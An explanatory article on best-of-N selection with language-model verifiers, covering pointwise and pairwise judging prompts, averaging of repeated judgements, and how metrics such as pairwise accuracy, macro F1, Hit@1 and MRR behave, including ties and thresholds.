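# Pairwise and pointwise judgement by language models that select among sampled outputs

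## Why a model is asked to choose among sampled outputs

Best-of-N selection can improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The model attempts the same problem N times, a further step ranks the attempts, and the system returns the top-ranked one. The model that makes the attempts is the generator, each attempt is a candidate, and a model that judges candidates is a verifier (some papers write "discriminator" or "judge"). One model can fill both roles, which researchers call self-verification. A verifier can work pointwise, giving one candidate a verdict or a score, or pairwise, taking two candidates in one prompt and picking one or scoring both.

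### What repeated sampling gains

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different reasoning and a different answer on each run.

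Suppose a generator solves some problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. All of $N$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p = 0.2$, five attempts contain a correct one 67% of the time and sixteen attempts 97% of the time. The average of this quantity over a set of problems is Pass@N. Pass@1 is the chance that a single returned output is correct. In practice, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sets out, researchers generate a larger batch of $n$ candidates, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random draw of $k$ contains at least one of them:

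$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The averaging matters because generators with the same Pass@1 can differ in Pass@5. If the generator solves each problem in one half of a benchmark with probability 0.4 and never solves any in the other half, Pass@1 is again 20%, but Pass@5 is only 46%, and Pass@k never exceeds 50% for any number of attempts.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how much repeated sampling can help. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues to be fixed by editing code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt worked on 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. These systems are long out of date, but current ones still show a gap between one attempt and many.

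None of this helps a user who doesn't know which attempt worked. A random pick from the pool is correct only as often as a single attempt, so the whole gain depends on having a way to select. Selection also has a limit, which Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) formalise in *LLM-as-an-Improver*. A selector returns a member of the pool, so it can never be right on a problem where every member is wrong. A better verifier moves accuracy towards Pass@N, but only better or more varied candidates can raise Pass@N itself.

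### A current example

Terminal-Bench V2 tests agents on command-line work such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Each of its 89 tasks comes with a test suite that automatically checks whether the agent finished the job (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt every task five times. Their verifier was an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose prompt contained the task and the records of two attempts. They ran the same method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues, with one candidate from each of three models.

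| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Pass@1 | After selection | Pass@N | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The Terminal-Bench row corresponds to roughly 74, 77 and 82 of 89 tasks. The verifier gained three tasks, while perfect selection would have gained eight. On the other five, GPT-5.5 produced a passing attempt but the system returned a failing one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this remainder the generation-verification gap, defined as Pass@N minus the success rate after selection. The gap here is 5.6 points. Kwok and colleagues describe their method as recovering a large portion of the headroom, which seems generous for three tasks out of eight. Three tasks is also weak evidence for anything beyond the direction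 of the effect.

The gain in the SWE-bench row is larger than the gain over the best single model, because Pass@1 there is the mean of three unequal models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone, and selection improved on that by 1.4 points, or about seven issues in 500.

Some of the seven or so Terminal-Bench tasks that no attempt passed may have been flawed. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, version 2.1 repairs 28 of the 89 tasks, where outside software had changed, time or memory limits were too tight for valid solutions, or the instructions did not match the tests. Models have also improved, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on 1 October with 87.64%. The Terminal-Bench team has since released a harder version 3.0, with 74 tasks, on which the best models reached about 34%. That leaves far more room above Pass@1, though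 it is unclear how much repeated sampling would add.

### When no model verifier is needed

Some tasks have a check that is more trustworthy and uses fewer resources. If a programming problem has a good test suite, the system can run every candidate and keep one that passes. A proof checker can mechanically accept or reject candidate proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. In these cases, raising Pass@N directly raises the number of problems solved.

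Proof checkers are more reliable than tests. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky test suites, which gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. They also found that in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Tests can therefore reject a correct candidate, and with hundreds of candidates there are many chances for a faulty one to pass by luck.

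When outputs end in a short final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, a system can return the most common answer. This method, called majority vote or self-consistency, can succeed even when the generator is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If the correct attempts all produce the same number and the wrong ones produce many different numbers, the correct number is still the most common. The guide's historical example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

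The guide's further claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of votes is too strong, because voting converges on the generator's most probable answer even when that answer is wrong. If 30% of attempts at a problem give the right answer and 40% agree on one particular wrong answer, a vote over a thousand attempts is almost never right, so it does worse than a single attempt. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested for this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with 64 samples per question from two small models. Voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy tended to rise a lot on the questions where voting helped. Both models are weak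 on this material, and Llama is barely better than guessing, so these rates probably don't carry over to strong models.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) gives better figures for stronger generators. Ma and Zhang sampled 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from each of three open reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of working before answering). The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was therefore present 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). A perfect verifier could have selected it in those cases, but in the rest none of the samples was correct.

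Agreement among sampled outputs may become a poorer guide as models reason more. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared models with their reasoning switched on and off. On questions with open-ended answers, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 0.43 and 0.65 of the number without it. Majority vote relies on wrong answers differing from one another, and with reasoning they differ less. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence did not beat the plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model after statistical correction.

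Drawing more samples doesn't help voting much either. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem on MATH, a set of harder word problems, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The largest improvement in accuracy from voting, or from a trained scoring model, was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting picks the most common answer, so a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples has no effect on the result.

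### When a model has to judge

Voting also requires correct outputs to match each other. Two correct programs can differ on every line, which rules out an exact-match vote for code generation, as Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *V1*. If there are no tests either, someone or something has to read and judge the candidates. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the verifier gets a bug report and a set of proposed patches, but can't see the rest of the code or run anything.

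Mathematical proofs in ordinary prose are a similar case. Every attempt ends by asserting the same theorem, so counting conclusions doesn't help choose among them, and a proof checker can't check an argument until someone translates it into the checker's language. Open-ended requests may have no correct answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses requests that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and replies to these requests can only be better or worse than one another.

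### The two forms of prompt

Here is a pointwise prompt for a small programming problem.

```
Problem: Write a Python function that returns the second-largest
distinct value in a list. The list has at least two distinct values.

Solution:
def f(xs): return sorted(xs)[-2]

Work through the solution, then give it a score from 1 (surely wrong)
to 10 (surely right).
```

The system sends this prompt once per candidate and keeps the candidate with the highest score. A pairwise prompt for the same problem shows the model two candidates together.

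```
Problem: Write a Python function that returns the second-largest
distinct value in a list. The list has at least two distinct values.

Solution A:
def f(xs): return sorted(xs)[-2]

Solution B:
def f(xs): return sorted(set(xs))[-2]

Work through both solutions, then name the one more likely to be right.
```

Solution A fails on the list 5, 5, 3, where it returns 5. A verifier that sees only A can miss this because the code looks reasonable. Solution B differs only in the call that removes duplicates, so a verifier that sees both can focus on whether duplicates matter.

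*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the two forms this way for code, and its pairwise prompt requires the model to choose one of the two solutions. Singh and colleagues instead ask the model to rate each solution in the pair, and they treat equal ratings as a tie.

### Pairwise prompts and pairwise metrics

The word "pairwise" also describes a way of measuring verifiers, and papers conflate the two uses. Pairwise accuracy is how often a verifier ranks the correct candidate higher in pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate. The verifier need not see both candidates together. Suppose a pointwise verifier scores a correct candidate 0.8 and two incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.9, each in a separate prompt. The correct candidate ranks above the incorrect one in one of the two pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 50%.

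To measure verifiers, Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, asked a model whether a single database query was correct, took the probability of "Yes" as the score, and computed accuracy over pairs of scores. Anjum (2025), in *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, reused the metric under the name "Pairwise Discrimination Accuracy" and wrote of evaluating "pairwise judgment", although the verifier in that study also scored each query individually. A reader who skims the results could easily conclude that the models had compared queries.

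Judging two attempts together can also be mistaken for pointwise judgement. Kwok and colleagues use a prompt that contains two attempts and asks for a score for each. Their formula writes each score as depending on one attempt only, but the other attempt was also in the prompt and may have affected the score.

Landesberg separated the effect of the prompt from that of the metric. GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs of replies twice, once by giving each reply a separate score from 0 to 100 and once with a prompt that presented both replies and allowed a tie. With ties counted as half right, agreement with the reference labels was about 20 points higher for the pairwise prompt. The labels and metric were the same both times, so the difference comes from the prompt.

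People who cannot check an AI system's outputs themselves may have another model check them, an approach known as scalable oversight, and they trust that model partly because of published accuracy figures. If a pairwise accuracy was computed from scores given to one output at a time, it is evidence about how well the model judges outputs individually. Anyone who relies on that figure to deploy a prompt that asks the model to compare outputs is using a checker that has not been tested.

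## Scoring each candidate on its own

A pointwise verifier scores each candidate in a separate call, so all the calls can run at the same time. Selection only requires the scores to rank the candidates correctly. A verifier that gave every correct program 0.52 and every incorrect one 0.51 would select perfectly, even though its scores would be poor estimates of the probability that a program is correct. Deciding whether the top candidate is good enough to use is harder, because it also requires a threshold.

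### The probability of "Yes"

The least expensive method generates a single token. The system shows the verifier the problem, the candidate and a question such as "Is this correct?", and takes the probability of "Yes" as the next token for the score. The softmax function computes this probability from the model's logits, the raw scores $z_v$ that it gives to each token $v$:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

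Suppose the verifier gives "Yes" a probability of 0.62 and "No" 0.31 for the program `sorted(xs)[-2]`, with the rest spread over tokens such as "The". The score is 0.62. Dividing it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" gives 0.67 instead, and stops stray tokens from affecting the ranking.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced a version of this score for a model's own answers, with "True" and "False" as the options, and called it P(True). When the prompt contained no worked examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. (Scores are well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the answers that score 0.7 are right.) Showing the model five other sampled answers to the same question helped, though a verifier shown other samples is no longer strictly pointwise.

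The method needs access to token probabilities. Chen and colleagues had the full set for the open models in their text-to-SQL study, but OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens. If "Yes" was among the five, they used its probability. If only "No" was, they used one minus its probability, and if neither was, they used zero. This rule can misorder candidates. For example, a candidate with "Yes" at 0.40 and "No" at 0.55 scores 0.40, while one with "No" at 0.50 and "Yes" missing from the top five scores 0.50, although "Yes" was less likely for the second. Such cases are probably rare, since a model asked a yes-or-no question usually puts nearly all its probability on the two answers.

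Some providers return no probabilities. Kwok and colleagues list GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models whose public interfaces return only text.

Models do not seem to be especially good at judging their own answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. After training, each model predicted whether its own answers and the other model's answers were correct, and neither had an advantage on its own answers. Qwen was the better judge, which the paper attributes to its knowing more of the right answers. When the models saw only the question and had to predict whether the answer would be right, the two did about equally well. Models without the extra training showed similar trends. A stronger verifier therefore seems more useful than one that matches the generator.

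### A verdict after reasoning

A one-token answer leaves the verifier no room to work anything out. To reject `sorted(xs)[-2]`, it would have to notice the problem with duplicates before writing a word. The alternative is to let it reason first and then read a score from its verdict. Anjum did this for database queries in five steps:

1. The prompt tells the model to determine whether the query is correct and to finish with a JSON object (a simple structured format) that has the key "correct".
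2. After the model has finished, a program finds that key and reads its value, true or false.
3. The softmax of the logits at that position gives the probability $\rho$ of the value that the model wrote.
4. The score is $\rho$ if the value is "true" and $1-\rho$ if it is "false".
5. If the program finds neither value, the score is −0.5.

The last step ranks a candidate with a failed judgement below one that the model rejected with certainty. Failures were common with Anjum's 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under a limit of 256 tokens, more than 94% of judgements failed. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens prevented most of these failures, and doubling it from there added less than 0.4% to pairwise accuracy. Even at 1,024 tokens, adding the database's tables to the prompt raised the failure rate from 6% to 19%. Retrying a failed judgement takes one more call, and seems better than ranking a candidate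 last because the verifier reached the token limit.

Without the probabilities, a verdict can give only two scores, so many pairs tie. Bare verdicts had a lower pairwise accuracy than Anjum's soft scores (34.5% versus 51.3%) because the metric counted ties as failures. The top-ranked query was correct about equally often with both methods.

The soft score also captures less doubt than it might appear to. The probability of the verdict depends on the reasoning that precedes it, and once the model has written that a query omits a condition, "false" is close to certain. Another run might have reasoned its way to "true". The quantity of interest is the average over all the lines of reasoning $r$ that the verifier could produce:

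$$P(\text{true}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{true} \mid r)$$

One call samples a single $r$. A yes-token score involves no such sampling, so repeating the call returns the same number apart from small numerical differences.

For models that return only text, Kwok and colleagues took the scores from a second model. GPT-5.5 wrote an analysis, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose token probabilities are available, read it and supplied the scores. This method had a pairwise accuracy of 80.1% on Terminal-Bench attempts, against 74.9% for the whole-number ratings that GPT-5.5 wrote itself. Their prompts each contained two attempts, so this gain and their other figures below may differ for pointwise scoring.

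The instructions can greatly change a model's verdicts. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-OSS-120B judge each of 204 proofs of competition problems five times and took the majority verdict. With a prompt written for strict olympiad grading, 94% of the proofs it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 45% of the correct proofs. With a general prompt for reviewing solutions, only 42% of the proofs it accepted were correct, but it accepted 95% of the correct proofs. A prompt that is too strict or too lenient harms selection mainly by giving many candidates the same verdict.

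### Ratings on a scale

A rating works with any model, because the system only has to read a number from the text. For code, Singh and colleagues prompt the pointwise verifier to trace the program on test cases, including edge cases, and then rate its correctness from 1 (incorrect) through 5 (borderline) to 10 (correct and robust). Their scale for mathematics is closer to a measure of confidence, where 8 means the answer is very likely correct and 10 means it is certainly correct.

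The verifier may use very little of the scale. One of Singh and colleagues' problems gives a list of group sizes and a list of elements, and the program must assign each group the first element that divides its size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs, four of them correct, then rated each one separately and gave twelve of them 10/10. The system broke the tie by picking the first of the twelve, a brute-force program that tries every element for every group. That program gives the right output on small examples but exceeds the time limit on large inputs.

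Singh and colleagues call this score saturation. Nine of the twelve programs with top marks were wrong, and one of the four correct programs got 3/10. Picking at random from the twelve would have been right 25% of the time, the same as picking at random from all sixteen, so the ratings did not improve the selection.

On another problem, all 16 programs got 10/10, and the system chose the only correct one because it came first. On a third, 15 programs got 10/10 and 14 of those were correct, but the first in the list was the one with an off-by-one error, so the system chose it. The order of the samples is arbitrary, so taking the first is equivalent to picking at random, and both outcomes were due to chance.

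Ratings that are spread out can also be wrong. On a problem about trading blocks in a binary string, the only correct program got 8/10 and an incorrect one got 10/10. Singh and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have marked the correct program down for its length.

These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem and used a small model as the verifier, so they don't show how common saturation is. Kwok and colleagues measured how often stronger models gave the same rating to a successful attempt and a failed one. GPT-5.5, rating on a scale of 1 to 10, did so in 10.9% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 26.7%. Replacing the model's written rating with the expected rating, calculated from the probabilities of all the rating tokens, removed the ties.

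A finer grading scale does not always improve selection. Mahdavi and colleagues compared yes-or-no verdicts with grades on a seven-point scale for selecting proofs and found no consistent advantage for the grades, although two earlier studies had found one. They averaged 32 judgements per proof with each method. An average of 32 yes-or-no verdicts can already take 33 values, so the seven-point scale could add little resolution. The grades were better for finding the best of several incorrect proofs, which is useful only if partial credit counts.

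### Averaging several judgements

When a verifier reasons before it scores, its score for the same candidate varies from run to run. The system can make $K$ independent calls per candidate and average the scores, which takes $K$ times the compute. A simple model shows how much this could help.

Suppose that each score equals the candidate's true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the quality of a correct candidate exceeds that of an incorrect one by $d$. The difference between their two scores then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, because the variances of the two errors add. The correct candidate scores higher with probability

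$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If $d = s$, the verifier ranks the pair correctly 76% of the time. Averaging $K$ judgements divides the standard deviation of each error by $\sqrt{K}$, so with four judgements the probability rises to $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 92%.

Selection from a larger pool is harder because the correct candidate has to outscore every incorrect one. When $d = s$, a verifier that judges each candidate once ranks three pairs out of four correctly, but it picks the one correct candidate among sixteen only 26% of the time. With four judgements per candidate, that rises to 59%.

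### Errors that do not average out

The model assumes that every call makes a fresh error. If the verifier believes on every run that a brute-force program is fast enough, a thousand runs will produce a thousand high ratings. To allow for this, let each candidate also have a fixed error, with standard deviation $b$, that recurs in every judgement. The probability of ranking the pair correctly becomes

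$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\,(b^2 + s^2/K)}}\right)$$

More judgements shrink only the second term in the denominator. Suppose that a single judgement is still right 76% of the time, but that half of the error variance recurs:

| Judgements averaged | All errors independent | Half of the error variance recurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 4 | 92% | 81% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 84% |

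Measurements on Terminal-Bench look more like the right-hand column. When Kwok and colleagues went from one judgement to 16, pairwise accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.5%. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would have passed 99%. Fitting the formula to their two figures implies that about three quarters of the error variance recurs from one judgement to the next, and that more repetitions would never raise accuracy much past 78%. The fit is rough because it counts any difference between easy and hard pairs as recurring error.

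The normal distribution fits these data well. Kwok and colleagues found that the correct attempt led by an average of about 0.8 standard deviations of the score difference. If the score differences are normally distributed, that lead gives an accuracy of $\Phi(0.8)$, or 79%, close to the 77.5% they observed.

Voting over repeated verdicts reaches higher accuracy when the verifier has a smaller recurring error. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, used reinforcement learning to train a model solely to verify answers to competition mathematics problems. In each call, the model reasons about one solution and ends with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. They tested it on the AIME, an American high-school competition, with 64 solutions to each problem and up to 64 verdicts on each solution. On the 2024 problems, majority voting over the verdicts raised accuracy from 94.5% to 97.5%. On the 2025 problems,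 accuracy levelled off at 96.0%. The 2025 figure is probably fairer, because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to choose which version of the model to keep. They attribute the remaining failures to biases in the model that more computation can't remove.

Shi and Jin also used the verdicts to select answers. With only a few verdicts per candidate and many candidates, the highest average can easily belong to a wrong candidate that was lucky. Their method pools the verdicts on all candidates that reach the same final answer $a$, and subtracts a penalty from answers that have few verdicts:

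$$r(a) - \alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{N_a M + 1}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the average verdict, $N$ the number of candidates, $M$ the number of verdicts on each, and $N_a$ the number of candidates that give answer $a$. A very large $\alpha$ turns the rule into a majority vote among the candidates. Shi and Jin set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

With 256 candidates and 64 verdicts on each, or 16,384 verification calls per problem, this rule solved 83.3% of the 2025 problems, against 70% for majority vote and 93.3% for perfect selection. Of the 30 problems, perfect selection solved three that this rule missed. Each of the three had only one correct candidate among the 256 and required spatial reasoning, at which the underlying model is weak.

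Proofs show the same levelling off. Mahdavi and colleagues had models select the best of eight proofs by average verdict. The results improved up to about 32 judgements per proof and then stopped improving, and the first few judgements helped much more per call than later ones. Judging eight proofs 32 times each takes 256 calls per problem. GPT-OSS-120B used an average of roughly 12,700 to 16,800 tokens per judgement on two other sets of proofs, and at that length 256 calls would use three or four million tokens.

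Stronger models also make recurring errors. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 check 48 attempted proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking the majority of five judgements did not fix this, nor did including a reference solution in the prompt, even though a considerably weaker model had written the proofs.

Averaging a verifier's repeated judgements can preserve information that a majority vote discards. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a verifier often caught the mistake in a proof in at least one of its judgements. If one judgement in five catches it, a majority vote still accepts the proof, but its average score is 0.8, which ranks it below a proof that all five judgements accept. They also had the model choose the best of its own judgements. On the 204 competition proofs, this raised the share of correct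 proofs among those GPT-OSS-120B accepted from 46% to 54%. It did not improve selection among candidates, possibly because the averages already reflected the dissenting judgements.

Reducing a recurring error requires combining judgements that err in different ways. Kwok and colleagues asked separately whether an attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right format, and whether its logs were free of signs of failure. Each question alone gave a pairwise accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and averaging the three gave 78.3%. Mahdavi and colleagues combined different verifier models, but the combinations generally did no better than the best single verifier. The one combination that did better included a small model trained on proofs from the same collection as the test set.

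## Measuring a verifier with pairwise accuracy, F1, Hit@1 and MRR

Testing a verifier requires a set of problems with several candidates each, and every candidate labelled correct or incorrect. Chen and colleagues tested their text-to-SQL verifiers with pairwise accuracy, macro F1, Hit@1 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), and Anjum reused all four metrics. The same scores can do well on one metric and poorly on another. Macro F1 depends on how large each score is, while the other three depend only on how the candidates for one problem rank against each other.

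### One batch, four results

Suppose a pointwise verifier has scored five candidates for one problem, and accepts any candidate that scores above 0.5.

| Rank | Score | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | incorrect | accept |
| 2 | 0.88 | correct | accept |
| 3 | 0.74 | correct | accept |
| 4 | 0.60 | incorrect | accept |
| 5 | 0.35 | incorrect | reject |

Two correct and three incorrect candidates make six correct–incorrect pairs. Each correct candidate outscores the incorrect ones at 0.60 and 0.35 but not the one at 0.91, so pairwise accuracy is 4/6, or 67%.

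Hit@1 is 1 if the top-ranked candidate is correct and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. Its average over problems is the share of problems on which best-of-N selection returns a correct output.

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked correct candidate, so here it is 1/2. MRR is the average reciprocal rank over problems.

Macro F1 uses the verdicts. For each class, precision is the share of the verifier's verdicts for that class that are right (for "correct", it tends to fall when correct candidates are rare), and recall is the share of the class that the verifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it in counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

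$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The verifier accepts both correct candidates and two of the three incorrect ones, so F1 for the class "correct" is 4/(4 + 2) = 0.667. It rejects only the remaining incorrect one, so F1 for the class "incorrect" is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.583.

Pairwise accuracy alone would make this verifier look moderately good, yet the system would return a wrong answer. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for models that score replies, calls best-of-N accuracy the stricter metric because a single incorrect candidate that outranks the best one is enough to fail the problem. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of code verifiers, cites earlier evidence that accuracy over several candidates at once predicts best-of-N performance better than accuracy on isolated pairs does, though that correlation was still weak.

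MRR and Hit@1 can also rank two verifiers differently. If one verifier puts a correct candidate first on half of the problems and fifth on the rest, its Hit@1 is 50% and its MRR is 0.60. If another puts a correct candidate first on 40% of the problems and second on the rest, its Hit@1 is lower, at 40%, but its MRR is higher, at 0.70. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) describes MRR as a soft version of the hit rate, since it gives partial credit for near misses. That credit makes sense if a person or a second verifier will look at the top few candidates. If the system returns only one, a correct candidate in second place doesn't help the user.

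Pairwise accuracy weights questions unequally when their pairs are pooled. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses the metric under the name "within-question discrimination", with 30 sampled answers per question, and pools the pairs from all questions. A question with 15 correct answers contributes 225 pairs, while a question with one correct answer contributes 29. The pooled figure therefore gives little weight to questions on which correct answers are rare, where good selection would help most. Averaging the accuracies of individual questions removes this weighting, but the accuracies are noisier for questions with few pairs.

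### Thresholds and constant verdicts

Halving every score in the batch preserves the order, so pairwise accuracy, Hit@1 and reciprocal rank stay the same. But the highest score is now 0.455, so the verifier rejects everything. F1 for "correct" is 0, F1 for "incorrect" is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, and macro F1 falls to 0.375.

Moving the threshold can have the opposite effect. With the original scores and a threshold of 0.7, the verifier accepts the top three candidates and both F1 scores are 0.8, so macro F1 is also 0.8. Macro F1 measures a verifier together with its threshold. To compare verifiers fairly, a tester should choose each one's threshold on separate data. A threshold of 0.5 is not a neutral default, even for well-calibrated scores. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 for a single class is half the F1 it achieves.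 If the best achievable F1 is 0.6, the best threshold is 0.3.

The 0.375 above is a case of a general formula. Suppose a verifier gives every candidate the same verdict, and a share $p$ of the $n$ candidates belongs to the class it names. For that class there are $pn$ true positives, $(1-p)n$ false positives and no false negatives, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The other class has an F1 of zero, because the verifier never names it. The average is

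$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

If three of five candidates are incorrect ($p = 0.6$), a verifier that labels every candidate incorrect has a macro F1 of 0.375. With equal classes, giving every candidate the same verdict yields one third, and the score cannot exceed one half whatever the class balance. When several verifiers have exactly the same macro F1, as with the 37.09% that recurs in Anjum's results, they probably all gave every candidate the same verdict, though they may still rank candidates well.

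F1 for the class "correct" alone can be misleading in the other direction. If 80% of the candidates are correct, accepting everything gives an F1 of 0.89. Lipton and colleagues show that a verifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by accepting everything.

Some authors use a second formula for macro F1, as Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. They average precision and recall over the classes first, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the batch above, the averages are 0.75 for precision and 0.667 for recall, which gives 0.706 instead of 0.583. The two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. They agree for a constant verdict if the undefined precision of the unused class counts as zero.

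### Ties

The treatment of ties matters most for verifiers that give only verdicts. Let $t$ be the share of correct candidates that a yes-or-no verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of incorrect candidates that it accepts. A correct candidate ranks above an incorrect one only if the verifier accepts the first and rejects the second. If that is the only outcome that counts as a success, pairwise accuracy is

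$$t(1-f)$$

The two candidates get the same verdict with probability $tf + (1-t)(1-f)$. Half credit for these ties, which is what a coin flip would earn on average, gives

$$t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1+t-f}{2}$$

Half-credit pairwise accuracy equals balanced accuracy, the average of the verifier's accuracy on correct candidates, $t$, and on incorrect ones, $1-f$. A verifier with $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.45$ has a strict pairwise accuracy of 38.5% and a half-credit accuracy of 62.5%. Some papers leave out tied pairs. This verifier orders 38.5% of pairs correctly and 13.5% wrongly, so its accuracy without ties is 74%.

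A verifier that accepts half of all candidates at random gets 25% strict accuracy, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a verifier is worse than random guessing. Anjum's strict accuracy of 34.5% for bare verdicts could come from a verifier with some skill or from one with none.

In *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, Muschelli (2019) derives two formulas for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard statistic that equals pairwise accuracy over pairs from anywhere in the test set. The strict formula gives tied pairs no credit, and the other gives them half credit. In an example of 169 cases, the strict value was 0.364 and the half-credit value was 0.604. Most statistical software gives half credit, but two Stata commands used different rules and returned different values for the same data.

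The strict formula also assumes that $t$ and $f$ are the same on every problem. Suppose a verifier accepts every candidate on half of the problems and rejects every candidate on the other half. Overall, $t$ and $f$ are both 0.5, so the formula predicts 25%. But every pair within a problem is tied, so the actual strict accuracy is zero. Half-credit accuracy is 50% whether it is calculated from the overall rates or problem by problem, provided every problem has equal weight. Verifiers are often more lenient on some problems than on others, so half credit is the safer rule when comparing verdicts with finer scores.

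The natural rule for Hit@1 is to credit the share of top-scoring candidates that are correct, which gives 0.25 for the twelve programs tied at 10/10 in Singh and colleagues' example. Their reciprocal rank ranges from 1, if a correct program comes first, to 1/10, if all nine incorrect ones precede it, and averages 0.48 over random orders. *Don't Forget to Connect! Improving RAG with Graph-based Reranking* (2024), which is about ranking documents for a search system, proposes a simpler fix that averages the best and worst ranks a tied item could have.

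Evaluation code that just sorts the scores may inflate Hit@1 when candidates tie, because many sorting routines keep tied items in their original order. If the test file lists the correct candidate first for each problem, a verifier that gives every candidate the same score will appear to have a Hit@1 of 100%. Shuffling the candidates before scoring prevents this.

When the labels are grades instead of correct or incorrect, two candidates can be equally good, so a metric that doesn't allow for ties can penalize a verifier for correctly rating them as equal. *Ties Matter* (2023) treats each pair as a three-way choice (first better, second better, tie) and computes separate precision and recall for ties.

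### Chance levels and ceilings

Half-credit pairwise accuracy has a chance level of 50% on any test set, but the chance levels of Hit@1 and MRR depend on the candidates.

If $c$ of a problem's $N$ candidates are correct, a random choice is right with probability $c/N$. The average of $c/N$ over problems is the chance level for Hit@1 and equals the pool's Pass@1, while the highest possible Hit@1 is Pass@N.

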